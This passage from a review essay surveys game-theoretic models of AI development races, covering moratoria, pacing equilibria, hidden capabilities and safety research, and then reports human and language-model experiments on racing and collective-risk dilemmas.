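Roussel and colleagues also assume that a catastrophe would hurt both winner and loser, yet conclude that self-interest can lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee a win.

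Consider two equally capable states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. With one of the paper's settings for how far capability decides the result, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Whether this is worth the added risk depends on *C*:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
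| Below 1.6 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Both pause or both race |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In the middle row, a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The game is a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If the loser still gets 0.3, for instance from using the technology later, the limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A less predictable race also lowers the limits, because sprinting then improves a state's chances less. A state far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning at equal speed would pause even if its rival raced. The rival could raise its own chance from 5% to 19% by racing, and would do so unless it put the cost of catastrophe above about 3.9.

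Both papers assume shared ruin, so that assumption can't explain their opposite results. One difference is whether a rival might also wait. In the suicide-region example, two developers that both held off would get 0 each, which is better than the −30 from deploying first, so this would also be a stag hunt. The paper excludes this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that if one developer holds off, its rival will deploy. It names this as its difference from Abraham and colleagues' model, in which both countries are still deciding whether to race.

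The papers also disagree about whether a party that holds back can still win. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins 18% of the time and then builds a safe superintelligence, so pausing lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the state had no chance of winning, pausing would not lower the risk. *C* would then cancel out of its decision, just as *D* does in the suicide region, and it would race against a racing rival however terrible the catastrophe.

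The suicide region therefore best describes the last days of a close race, when a rival has a system ready and will release it whatever the other side does. Earlier, when both sides can still stop, it leaves out their best option. But the moratorium model may make pausing look better than it is, because in that model a pause removes all the risk and one of the states still gets its superintelligence afterwards. If pausing lowered the risk only from 15% to 10%, each of two equal states would pause alongside the other only if it put *C* above about 2.5, instead of 1.6.

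The two papers also make opposite predictions about growing fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that, under its assumptions, even a disaster like Chernobyl would not slow developers down, and notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. Roussel and colleagues expect that enough fear would make a moratorium rational, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear is growing. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because states that have become more afraid may still be below the limit at which they would pause, or may be in the middle row of the table, stuck in a joint race. Polls also measure the public's fear, which may differ a lot from that of the people who decide whether to race.

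### What winning is worth

The models so far treat a safe victory as a prize. Katzke and Futerman change that assumption, because even a state that kept control of its superintelligence would risk foreign attack and a seizure of power at home. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets just 2 because of these risks, and the other gets 0.

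With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will, which supports their view that even very imperfect inspections could work. But the figure depends on the assumption that a state holding back alone does only one point worse than in a joint race. A state at the mercy of a rival's superintelligence would surely lose more than that. If holding back alone were worth −20, each state would need to be about 72% sure that the other would hold back.

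### Competing for limited resources

Safety and speed also compete for the same engineers and computer chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this by giving firms limited resources to divide between the two. When there are more firms in the model, more of the industry's total resources go to speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

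Once the number of firms passes a critical level, building the AI has a negative expected value for them, yet they keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning explains the suicide region, but here it applies only when there are many firms. Below the critical level, giving each firm more chips can lower the risk because some of the chips go to safety, but above it, more chips raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms.

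*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model, in which each company decides once what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The model separates two reasons why companies develop AI faster than would be good for them jointly. Each hopes to win the market, and each counts only its own part of the harm that its speed could do to all of them. In an illustrative case, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

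Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap between those two risks, but the contest's share is 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal. It is also lower, at 44%, if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan did not measure the strength of the contest directly, but assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research and set the strength to match. The result does show that impatience and disregard for others' losses would not be enough to make companies in the model race that fast.

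More companies also mean more total risk in the cases that Gan calculates. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Merging two developers into one would therefore reduce the danger, while merging five into three would increase it. This makes the case for having fewer AI companies weaker than the other models suggest, unless the aim is to have only one.

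### What a single decision leaves out

Real developers can watch what a rival does, respond to it and start again after a pause. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses stays paused even if its rival turns out to be racing, so its chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. If it could notice within a month and start again, it might lose little more than that month, which would make pausing much less risky. Being able to restart quickly also makes a joint pause easier to break. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a series of moves would be more realistic, and expect that states would then pause only until getting ahead of the rival became worth more than further safety work.

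A company that decides only once also can't slow down when the danger rises. In Gan's illustrative case, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, but each company has to choose one research share for the whole period. A company that could change its share might move quickly at first and more cautiously near the end.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead model two firms that can see each other's capabilities and pause or restart at any time, so the prospect of a future race can give both firms a reason to hold back.

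## When rival developers would slow down out of self-interest

Fudenberg and Koh, two economists, ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Each of the two firms in their model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a lead of 1 equals a year of full-speed development. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Safety here means things like research on controlling AI systems and the readiness of institutions, which together set a threshold, the level of capability the world can handle at that moment.

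There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

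Meanwhile, the firms earn money from what they have already built. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a yearly rate of *α* and lowers its rival's at a yearly rate of *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance equally. With *α* at 0.2 and *β* at 0.1, for example, a firm's profit grows by about 20% a year if it races while its rival pauses, and by about 10% if both race.

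The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### What racing and pacing are worth

The paper compares a racing strategy, in which a firm develops at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is too far behind. If one firm is behind the other, the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait.

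Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* − *β* is 0.1, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Both start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk, which makes each firm worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current yearly profit. If they race, their profits grow by 10% a year but could end at any time. With a constant hazard of *λ*, each firm is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *λ*):

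| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 |

Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so pacing is better for both firms once the hazard exceeds 5%. In general, pacing is better for both when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth both firms get when they both race.

The annual risk of disaster can be substantial and still fall below the level at which the two firms would prefer to slow down. At 3% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 26%, and if the firms race forever, one is certain to happen eventually. They still prefer to race because, at a 15% discount rate, profits twenty years away hardly matter to them. In this range the firms are in deadlock, meaning that both prefer racing to a mutual slowdown, and only people outside the firms would gain from slowing down.

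A hazard that grows during the race is harder to compare with the bar, so the paper defines the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the real, changing one. For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing, the effective hazard is about 6.4%.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

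Even if both firms would be better off pacing, pacing may not be an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is also better for both players, but each still gains by abandoning it. In this model, a firm that breaks away never gets a lead, because its rival sees the change at once and starts racing too. At a hazard of 8%, breaking away lowers the value of the firm's future from 10 to 7.7. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the firms can see each other without delay, permanent pacing from the threshold is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing, and never when both prefer racing.

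But racing can also be an equilibrium. A firm whose rival will race regardless can't reduce the danger by slowing down if their capabilities are equal, because the rival will pass the threshold anyway. If the firm is ahead, it can wait at the threshold and be safe until the rival overtakes it. But by waiting it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, or 10% a year with *α* at 0.2, so at a hazard of 8% it would rather keep racing.

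| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% | No | Yes |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but recovers part of it because its rival also progresses more slowly. The middle row is much like a stag hunt, where both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they both slow down.

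Even at the high hazard in the bottom row, two firms with equal capabilities would have no reason to slow down if each were convinced that the other would race no matter what. Racing nonetheless drops out of that row because the paper requires a strategy to be the best choice in every situation that could arise, including one where a firm has a lead, and a leader facing such a high hazard would do better to slow down for a while. A high hazard therefore rules out racing only if each firm expects the other to act sensibly in situations that neither has been in yet.

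The paper doesn't explain how firms that are already racing would switch to pacing, but one of its examples suggests that a leader would lose little by trying. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level, finds that the rival is still racing, and resumes racing. It ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives a more optimistic account of going first. It reports that in the one-shot model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, its rivals slow down too. But in Fudenberg and Koh's middle row, a rival that has settled on racing would overtake a firm that slowed down.

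Self-interested cooperation may also be less safe than pacing. When a firm's own progress is very profitable (*α* above the discount rate and hazard combined), there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns racing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, because each profits greatly from its turns in the lead, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

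### Starting above the threshold

Two firms that have already passed the threshold must pause before they can pace, and during the pause they face the hazard without any growth to offset it. At a hazard of 8%, the example's firms will accept this only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years, which means they can be no more than about 1.1 years of full-speed development above the threshold. If they are further above it, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. At a hazard of 12%, racing is less attractive and the longest acceptable pause grows to about 3.9 years. Firms that delay slowing down can therefore reach a point where it is no longer in their interest, even though their preferences haven't changed.

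Pacing is also demanding for the leader, which has to wait for the follower and give up its lead for good. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a reason why letting a rival catch up might make everyone safer. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology by chance, at different times. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

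A laggard that badly wants to win, and whose limited technology has a decent chance of working, deploys it before understanding it. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. When the states are less hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much of a chance, it waits. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous. So whether a leader should wait depends on how desperate its rival is, which the leader may find hard to judge.

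### Safety progress and patience

Firms give up less by pacing when safety work is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the bar falls from 5% to 2%. At a hazard of 3%, pacing is then worth 14.3 and racing still 12.5, so the firms from the first row of the table would prefer to pace. But racing would still be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows steadily with distance from the threshold, even safety progress close to full speed doesn't always rule racing out.

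Patience helps sustain pacing only if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when the danger is greatest. In the case where the hazard rises by one point a year, raising the discount rate from 15% to 25% lowers the effective hazard from 6.4% to 4.4%, which is too low for pacing to remain an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect how high it must be to sustain pacing, because the extra growth and the extra danger both start on the first day.

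The paper also finds that a higher hazard favours pacing, so some safety research could increase risk by leading firms to race. If researchers cut the hazard of systems above the threshold from 8% to 4% a year but did not move the threshold, two firms that had been pacing with no risk would now prefer to race and accept the 4% hazard.

Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their model and call it risk compensation. In one example with fairly low hostility, the states are most cautious when the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it. Neither deploys anything while one is behind, and if they draw level they use the safer version. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk, although a large enough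 improvement would lower it. Hostile states are more likely to be taking the greatest risk already, so safety improvements are less likely to backfire.

Together, the two models are a reason to prefer safety work that lets developers reach a higher level of capability without danger over work that makes a reckless system somewhat less reckless.

### Hidden capabilities

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But real AI companies have internal models they have not released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that the rival can't see the model until deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing now builds a lead before its rival can respond. Once the rival starts racing too, neither gains on the other, so the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

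How long a delay pacing can survive depends on the hazard and on how strongly the firms compete. The next table keeps *α* − *β* at 0.1, so the bar for preferring pacing stays at 5%, and applies the paper's formula at a hazard of 8%:

| Own gain (*α*) | Rival's loss (*β*) | Hazards at which both equilibria exist | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% to 10% | 8.2 years |
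| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% to 25% | 1.4 years |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 5% to 50% | 7 months |

In the first row, a secret lead is worth so little that the arrangement could survive years of hidden work. In the last row, where each firm's gains come mostly at the other's expense, it could survive only seven months. The limit is also short when the hazard is barely above the lower cutoff. At 5.1%, even the firms in the first row could tolerate only about two months of secrecy. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive however long secrecy lasts, because racing would be too dangerous even if the rival never responded.

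Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their research from inside. Their calculation may understate this benefit, since they assume that a hidden model can't cause a disaster until its release. If it could, a rival would face hidden dangers as well as a lead it couldn't match.

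Quicker detection is not always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop, perhaps because they have lost their teams and infrastructure. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they always stop no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would stay at its present level.

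If each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each would rather stop second. If the delay is very long, stopping alone is pointless, and there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop, but they go somewhat too far because each waits to see whether the other has stopped first.

The paper then supposes that each firm suspects its rival is a type that never stops. When suspicion is strong, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At middling levels of trust, there is also an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Better monitoring that speeds up detection modestly can eliminate this equilibrium, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A larger speedup can restore it, because a firm that stops first can then count on its rival to follow quickly.

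### Why seeing a rival can help or hurt

The 2016 one-shot model seems to support the opposite conclusion, since knowing rivals' capabilities could make its teams take more risks. The results differ because rivals can respond only in Fudenberg and Koh's model. There, a rival reacts by speeding up, so a firm gains nothing by moving first. In the one-shot model, a team that learns its rival is close cuts its precautions, and the race ends before the rival can react. The team learns only how capable its rival is, whereas a firm that can watch its rival over time also learns whether the rival is keeping to a safe pace.

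Even in a one-shot race, knowing a rival's capability can lower the risk if luck plays a large part. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably a lead results in victory. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

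Sides that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and race less hard, or that they are close and cut their precautions. If decisiveness is low, cutting precautions gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. As in the 2016 model, the race is at least as dangerous when each side knows only its own capability as when neither side knows even that.

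Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its 40. But it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so its mistaken belief that it was behind can't explain the whole build-up.

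Their example of the danger of openness is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched publicly in October 1957. The United States, which had not been in a hurry, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. This was the kind of quick response that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, yet it did not prevent a race. A response deters a rival only if the rival expects it and would rather avoid the race that follows. These cases show how the mechanisms could work, but they are a weak test because there is only one race for each combination of secrecy and gap.

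### How much depends on the assumptions

Firms can follow the threshold only if they know where it is, and nobody can measure it. A mistake could leave them worse off than if they had raced. Suppose the example's firms pace slightly above the true threshold, where the hazard is 8%. They then grow as slowly as pacing firms but face the same danger as racing ones, so each is worth 5.6, compared with 7.7 if they had raced. A small mistake would matter less if the hazard rose gradually from zero. The firms also need similar views of the hazard, since a firm that puts it at 3% will race whatever the other believes.

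The example also assumes that safety progress has a fixed speed. Pacing could change that speed, because AI companies do safety research themselves and some of it requires new models. If pacing slowed safety progress from 0.5 to 0.3, the firms in the example would prefer pacing only at hazards above 7%. If they used the time to move engineers and chips into safety work and raised the speed to 0.7, that threshold would fall to 3%.

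*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay deploying AI so they can learn from their rivals' experiments for free. Fewer firms then deploy than would maximize their joint profits. This delay would look like caution from outside, but it could end as soon as the rivals' results came in. The paper also finds that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike.

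Restraint can hold among more than two firms. The stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* applies to any number of firms, provided that all of them are rational and see each other's decisions immediately. A single firm that refuses to stop is a bigger problem than a larger number of firms. It might be an open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download and run. If such a developer is one year behind and moves at full speed while the leaders move at half speed, it catches up in two years. If it then passes the threshold, the leaders can't remove the hazard by slowing down, and the developer can't recall a model that others have copied. An agreement among the leaders would still have given safety researchers two years, which may or may not be enough for their work to make a difference.

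Followers could add to the risk even before they catch up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable firm's systems create danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the case where the loser's precautions also affect the risk, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. If both sides' precautions affect the risk equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

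The most important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be that a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. With *β* at 0.1, a rival's extra year of progress reduces the firm's profit by about 10%, and the firm can still retaliate by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead models a winner-takes-all race, where a threat to race in response is useless once a rival has won. According to that paper, inspections of AGI research would slow the race during development but make its final "breakout" stage less stable. If companies expect a final race that only one of them can win, they have a reason to abandon pacing shortly before it, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to abandon pacing even sooner.

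## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The game-theoretic models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test whether people and AI models do this in a race. The players are students, online volunteers and chatbots competing for points or small sums of money, so the results are better evidence of how competition changes people's choices than of what a particular company will do.

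### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and put each in charge of an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

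Choosing Unsafe also put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser kept its small earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

The maximum risk decides which game the players are in. If each player picks one option and sticks to it, they can expect these totals:

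| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At a maximum of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, but at 60% they get less than half as much. A maximum between about 13% and 51% would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but the experiment didn't test any in that range.

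Players could also switch between the two options, which brings back the temptation to cheat. One Unsafe round beats a rival who is always Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe once would run a risk of about 7% and could expect 103 points instead of 59. With a maximum risk of 90%, the player would run a risk of 10% and could expect 99 points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices was 56% at both risk levels. At that rate, a winner would face a risk of about a third when the maximum was 60% and about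 a half when it was 90%.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

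The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this link was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. The researchers also warn that these are only associations, since each choice depends on the whole race before it.

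The experiment's biggest limitation for questions about catastrophe is that the risk was private. Suppose the maximum setback risk is 90%, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies its rival. After nine rounds, the copier loses by half a step but keeps 16.6 points, more than the 11.8 the winner can expect after accounting for the setback risk. If the setback wiped out both players' earnings, as a shared catastrophe would, the copier could expect 1.7 points. The experiment is useful evidence of how people react to a rival, but it didn't test how they treat a danger that threatens everyone.

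### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The design comes from an evolutionary model that Han and three colleagues published in 2020. Models of this kind show which strategies become common in a population whose players tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. They don't assume that anyone calculates an equilibrium.

In the version used for the experiment, the players split 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player loses 1 point for its precautions. When one player is Unsafe and the other is Safe, the Unsafe player therefore gets 2.4 points and the Safe player gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

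Fernández Domingos and Han gave their simulated players four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this model. When success strongly influences which strategies spread, the rebuilt model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time if the maximum risk is 10%, 98% if it is 60%, and 2% if it is 90%.

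Real people showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. The model comes close to their behaviour only if success barely affects which strategy players copy and players often switch at random. With that much randomness, all four strategies stay fairly common and the predicted share of Unsafe choices stays near half, so the match only weakly supports the theory.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

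The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices at each level for the five models with published figures, based on ten races per level, beside those for people:

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
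| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also chose Safe at 60% risk. If so, it nearly always made the best choice for both players together, since mutual Unsafe play has a higher payoff than mutual Safe play only at 10% risk. Playing against a copy of itself made this easier, because the copy was likely to make the same choice.

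GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people varied far more. The researchers grouped all the races by sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into just three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's moves. Even for people, a statistical model that also included the gap, the round and the risk level predicted choices only slightly better than guessing.

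Instructions had a very large effect on the models' choices. The researchers told some models that they were playing as an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People chose Unsafe 49% to 62% of the time on average, whatever their own appetite for risk.

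In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat as the human study's title suggests. Given no description of its attitude to risk, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. But this is a poor test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changes the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player race.

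It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story. Stronger models would probably do better on the arithmetic, but the test is a reason not to treat every choice as a considered strategy.

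### Language models in other high-stakes games

The race is a single game, tested at a few risk levels. *GT-HarmBench* covers more situations, with 1,535 written scenarios based on a database of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude 4.5 Opus chose to accept the limits.

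Fifteen models played the scenarios, again mostly against themselves. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time, with large differences between models and games:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

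GPT-5.2 did much better in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would have gained by defecting, than in the stag hunt. In theory, the stag hunt is the easiest of these games, since neither player gains by abandoning joint restraint. But it still requires trust, and the models could not talk to each other.

The models' choices also depended on how a scenario presented the payoffs. They chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often when the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios included explicit numbers. Given only the numbers, without a story, they chose the self-interested option in the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. Some of the restraint in the table therefore depends on the story, perhaps because it makes a model more likely to consider the people who would be harmed.

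The researchers also tested remedies by describing them in the prompt. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points in the six models tested. Contracts raised it by only 3 points on average. In the game of chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often drove straight on once they expected the other side to swerve. Non-binding messages increased crashes to 26%. Game theory predicts that more trust can have this effect in chicken.

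### If AI systems advise developers or act for them

These results would matter if companies asked AI models whether to delay a release, or let AI agents make such decisions themselves. Human advisers disagree, but copies of the same model may all give similar advice. If all developers consulted the same model about a prisoner's dilemma, nearly all would get advice to hold back from Claude 4.5 Opus, or to race from Grok 4.1 Fast.

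Developers that used different models would face a harder problem. In *GT-HarmBench*, models reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. If the model advising a company kept recommending restraint while rivals raced, the company would have a reason to replace it or tell it to be bolder. Developers would then face the same collective action problem when choosing and instructing their models. A company could also get more aggressive advice unintentionally, for instance by giving the model a table of expected profits instead of a description of the danger.

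But the tests use short scenarios with fixed options. A real adviser could ask what the rival had promised, suggest inspections or propose a joint delay, and a company could ignore its advice. The figures also come from particular models, and newer versions may behave differently.

### Experiments with a shared danger point

Climate researchers have run experiments in which everyone shares the loss. Milinski and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

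If all six paid €2 a round, each would go home with €20. If nobody paid anything, each could expect €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that even at 90%, only about half the groups reached the target. A higher risk led people to contribute more. But most groups narrowly missed the target, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so they gave up much of their money and still risked losing the rest.

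Those groups knew exactly how much they needed. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested what happens when people don't know the exact amount. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, then decided how many chips to buy.

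The number of chips needed was 150 in one version. In the others, the computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after the students had made their decisions:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

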